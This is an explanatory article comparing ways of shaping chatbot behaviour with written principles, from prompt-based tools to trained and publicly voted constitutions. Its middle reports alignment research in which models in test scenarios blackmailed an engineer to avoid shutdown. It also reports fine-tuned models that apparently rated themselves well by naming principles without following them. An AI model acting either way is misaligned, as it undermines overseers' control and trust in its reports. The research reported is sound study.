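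In December 2026, Google Cloud's *Use AI-powered prompt writing tools* still explained how to use the feature. Users run a prompt, click "Refine prompt", and either type feedback or pick a ready-made option such as "Make shorter" or "More professional". According to Google Cloud's *Agent Studio capabilities*, they can also type a command to revise the prompt based on their feedback.

A rewritten prompt is probably all most people need for a single correction, since they can still read it and undo the change. This is more awkward after ten corrections, because the prompt may have no separate sentence for each one. Participants in ConstitutionMaker's formative study wanted to switch off one principle and see what changed. To reverse an early correction in a rewritten prompt, the user has to work out which words came from it, and later rewrites may have changed those words.

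## From one user's principles to trained and shared constitutions

ConstitutionMaker and ConstitutionalExperts both put principles in a prompt and leave the model unchanged. Other projects train a model on its constitution, infer principles from choices people have already made, or settle disagreements by asking a large group to vote on the principles.

### Having the model check its answers

Listing a principle in the prompt doesn't guarantee the model will follow it. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models check their answers before giving them to the user. The model first answers with the whole constitution in its prompt, as a ConstitutionMaker bot does. It then rates its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any rating is below 3, it writes a critique and revises the answer. This is similar to the first stage of Constitutional AI, but it happens while the user waits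 and involves no training.

Bell and colleagues wrote two constitutions with principles the models had not learned in training, such as "Include a historical parallel from a non-Western context". They ran 500 prompts with each constitution and used GPT-4.1 to judge how often the answers violated a principle.

| Model | 12 principles, prompt only | 12 principles, with revision | 10 principles, prompt only | 10 principles, with revision |
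| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 7.7% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3% | 13.3% | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 2.9% | 13.8% | 7.7% |

GPT-4.1 agreed with human raters on violations 81% of the time for one constitution and 89% for the other, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. The results in the prompt-only columns, which correspond to what ConstitutionMaker does, vary widely between models.

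Checking against the 12 principles took GPT-4.1 Mini five times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as using the prompt alone. With a constitution that asked only for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which the model had already learned, checking took 3.7 times as many tokens and reduced violations from 0.27% to 0.20%. The extra computation is easier to justify for unusual principles, which people often use ConstitutionMaker to write.

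### Training a model on its principles

Fine-tuning can remove most of that overhead. Bell and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Mini on 1,664 of the revised answers, then tested it without the constitution in its prompt. Its average rating rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5, close to the full checking procedure's 4.65. Training the model instead to prefer the revised answers over the originals barely helped, raising its average only to 1.70.

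However, the checking procedure sometimes produced worse answers with a fine-tuned model than with an ordinary one. Bell and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned models had learned to mention principles by name without satisfying them, and so gave themselves good ratings. If so, GPT-4.1 may also have rated the fine-tuned model too generously.

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out that the ConstitutionMaker researchers did not fine-tune a model or evaluate how well their principles would steer one. The C3AI team ran two tests on how the wording of principles matters.

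The first used 1,800 conversations in which a person had chosen between two answers. For each of 185 principles, a small model, Llama-3-8B, picked the answer that fit the principle better. Its picks matched the person's 57.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Positively framed principles, such as choosing the "most reliable" answer, matched people's choices more often than negatively framed ones, with an odds ratio of 1.27. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe this as 27% more likely, but the 27% increase is in the odds, which would raise a match rate of 55% to about 61%.

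For the second test, Kyrychenko and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama-3-8B on 58 principles from Anthropic. Another copy of Llama-3-8B then compared the fine-tuned model's answers with the original model's, one principle at a time. The fine-tuned model won 63% of comparisons on avoiding aggression and 62% on caution about medical advice, both negatively framed principles, but only 25% on putting humanity first, a positively framed one. They conclude that positive principles fit people's preferences better, but that fine-tuned models follow negative ones better.

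This is weak evidence about the effect of wording. The researchers labeled existing principles as positive or negative instead of writing the same principle both ways, and many of the negative ones were specific cautions while many of the positive ones were broad ideals. All the fine-tuning conversations came from a dataset about harm, which would teach caution however the principles were worded. The lowest-scoring principle (23%) was negatively framed. The researchers also didn't ask people which principles they preferred, so the first test may partly show which wording Llama-3-8B interprets more accurately.

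Averaged over all 58 principles, the fine-tuned model won only 45.5% of comparisons with the original model. By this measure, it followed its own constitution slightly less well, even though it scored better on safety tests. Safety tests therefore can't replace checking each principle.

Anthropic has had better results from training on the reasons behind principles. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional scenarios where a model working on its own could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on generated documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to target blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of similar documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

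They also compared training on good behavior with training on explanations of it. Examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%, averaged over three kinds of scenario. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. In the most efficient training data, users instead asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Three million tokens of this worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the temptation scenarios. Without the rewriting step, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

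Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that the models could still misbehave in situations the tests don't cover. But the results suggest that anyone who fine-tunes a model on users' principles might do well to include the kind of rationales that ConstitutionMaker collects and then omits from the bot's prompt. Nobody has tested this on something like a travel bot.

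A prompt is the practical choice while a designer is still changing the principles every few minutes. Training makes more sense once the principles are stable and the bot has many users, because it avoids the cost of long prompts and repeated checks on every answer.

### Inferring principles from people's choices

AI developers already have large datasets in which people chose the better of two answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI*, by Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), is a method for finding principles that would explain those choices. Unlike ConstitutionMaker, it needs no new interaction with users. It has five steps:

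1. A model looks at each pair of answers and proposes principles that could explain the choice.
2. A program groups similar principles using embeddings.
3. It keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, to see how often the principle predicts the person's choice.
5. The program discards principles that rarely apply or predict badly, and keeps the best n.

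The aim is to find the constitution of at most n principles that lets a model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible. In one test, Findeis and colleagues reversed the choices in a dataset, so the worse answer counted as better. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices by default and 66% when given the inferred constitution. With the original choices, the constitution didn't improve agreement, because GPT-4o already shared most people's preferences.

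A principle can predict choices without being the reason for them, and Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one answer, the chatbot apologizes for not speaking the language and asks the user to rephrase in English. In the other, it says it doesn't understand "flurk" and "glooben" and asks for more context. A person preferred the second answer.

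The person's written explanation was about tone. They found the first answer "a little snarky" and the request for English dismissive. But the second answer is also longer and names the words the chatbot doesn't understand, so the choice alone could also support a principle asking for more detail. A model trained on that principle would write longer answers that could still be rude.

Bell and colleagues therefore developed Grounded Constitutional AI, which derives some principles from people's written reasons for their choices and others from a survey that asked what rules AI should follow in general. To test the method, they built a constitution with five principles from each source and compared it with one of the same length from Inverse Constitutional AI.

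Of 51 people who saw both constitutions, 41 preferred the grounded one for themselves and 10 preferred the other. They also favored the grounded one for governing AI across the United States, by 40 to 10 with one tie, and on moral grounding, by 43 to 2 with six ties.

When another 50 people rated individual principles without seeing either constitution as a whole, the grounded constitution's advantage disappeared. The Inverse Constitutional AI principles had slightly higher average ratings on every question, including moral grounding, though most of the differences were not significant. Bell and colleagues think people value how a set of principles fits together. A simpler explanation is that people can only notice a missing topic when they see the whole list. Across the two questions about overall preference, all 70 explanations that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came with a vote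 for the grounded constitution.

Those topics are also more common in the survey than in people's reasons for choosing answers. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of survey responses and 0.7% of the reasons, and words related to safety appeared in 10.7% of survey responses and 2.5% of the reasons. The preference for the grounded constitution may therefore come more from the survey than from the written reasons, but the study didn't test the two separately.

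The same problem affects ConstitutionMaker. It asks users for reasons, which helps with cases like the flurk, although users often accepted a reason the model suggested. But people react to the answers they see, and current models rarely give seriously harmful answers in ordinary conversation. A designer could talk to VacationBot for 20 minutes without finding out what it tells a traveler who describes symptoms of a heart attack. The designer's kudos and critiques would then produce principles about budgets and itineraries, but none about emergencies.

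Designers can write such principles by hand or act out an emergency to see how the chatbot responds, but they have to think of the emergency first. A short list of general questions before the conversation starts, like those in the survey, would be easy to add.

### Asking a thousand people

Grounded Constitutional AI has no step for people to approve the result, and Bell and colleagues say developers should add one before using it. *Collective Constitutional AI*, by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), includes a vote. The researchers, from the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic, recruited 1,002 American adults chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI.

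Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could agree, disagree or pass on each statement, and had to vote on 30 before writing one. They cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, irrelevant and offensive statements, which left 275 of more than 1,100.

To choose among these, Polis first sorted participants by how they voted, which produced two groups. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' estimated probabilities of agreeing with it, and ranked the statements by score. This method favors statements that both groups can accept over those that only the majority likes. If one group contains 80% of participants, a statement supported by 95% of that group and 40% of the other has 84% support overall, but scores only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement supported by 75% of each group scores 0.56 and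 ranks higher.

The researchers kept enough top-ranked statements to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, which was 95, then merged similar statements and reworded them for training. They trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public constitution emphasized impartiality and access for people with disabilities more.

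The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about as well in language and math. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public-constitution model's answers to opinion surveys were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every American political group, probably because it more often declined to give opinions.

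Huang and colleagues did not measure how well either model followed its constitution. They also left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve. Participants voted on each statement separately, so the results don't show which of two popular principles should take priority.

A public vote also does not bind a developer. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe *Claude's Constitution* as a statement of Anthropic's own intentions for Claude and say that it plays a crucial role in training.

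### Drafting policies in a group

*PolicyPad*, by Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2026), has a few experts discuss rules together instead of having many people vote on them. The researchers first spent 15 weeks observing workshops in which nine mental health experts wrote rules for OpenAI. The experts had no model that followed their draft rules, so they couldn't see how a model would behave under them.

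PolicyPad combines a shared document with a private chat for each participant. The document goes into the model's prompt, and participants test it on sample conversations. They can also edit one of the model's answers together, and a second model then suggests a rule that would have produced the edited answer. Feng and colleagues took the idea of deriving rules from edits partly from ConstitutionMaker's rewrite feature.

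Twenty-two experts in mental health and law tested PolicyPad in eight groups. Each group also used a simpler version with the shared document and chat but without the built-in sample conversations and some other features. With PolicyPad, 51.9% of the rules were new compared with published policies such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, against 18.2% with the simpler version (40 new rules against 10). One group of lawyers wanted the model to explain what users can do, but to refer them to a lawyer for questions about what they should do.

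New rules aren't necessarily better. Experts who rated another group's policies found those written with the two versions about equally important and agreed with them equally. Participants also accepted every rule the model suggested, and one said they did so even when a suggestion wasn't quite right. Although they worked in groups, they rarely challenged one another, and Feng and colleagues think this may have been out of politeness.

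### Is ConstitutionMaker participatory?

| Method | Source of the principles | Who or what decides | How they reach the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConstitutionMaker | One designer's reactions to answers | The designer | Prompt |
| ConstitutionalExperts | A model's explanations of labeling mistakes | Scores on labeled examples | Prompt |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | A model's guesses about people's choices | How well each principle predicts them | Prompt |
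| Grounded Constitutional AI | People's reasons and general values | Scores, with no vote | Training |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Statements from the public | Votes, then researchers' editing | Training |
| PolicyPad | Experts' discussion and testing | Agreement within the group | Prompt |

ConstitutionMaker can reasonably be called participatory. People who can't train a model can use it to decide in their own words how a bot behaves, and they see the effect immediately. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI voted on abstract statements without seeing how a model would apply them, and each had about a thousandth of the influence. The experts in OpenAI's workshops wanted to try out their rules on a model, which ConstitutionMaker's users can do at every turn of the conversation.

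The argument against calling ConstitutionMaker participatory design is that most of the people a bot affects don't use the tool. Feng and colleagues note that participatory design usually involves a commitment to democratic legitimacy and to redistributing power. The people who wrote VacationBot's principles worked at a large technology company, and no travelers took part. Feng and colleagues classify ConstitutionMaker as a personalization tool, but that isn't quite right either, because its users were writing rules for a bot meant for other people.

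ConstitutionMaker also has no procedure for resolving disagreements between people. Petridis and colleagues proposed a pairwise check that would help a designer whose own rules conflict. But if a hotel chain wanted the bot to list ten hotels and travelers wanted it to list one, the check would find the conflict without settling whose rule should apply.

On balance, ConstitutionMaker is better described as a drafting tool that a participatory process could use, much as PolicyPad uses a version of its rewrite feature. Feng and colleagues suggest involving more people by running many small drafting groups in parallel and combining their policies with a tool like Polis. The groups would see how their rules work in practice, and voting in the Polis-like tool would show which rules have wide support. Someone would still have to decide which rule takes priority when two popular rules conflict.
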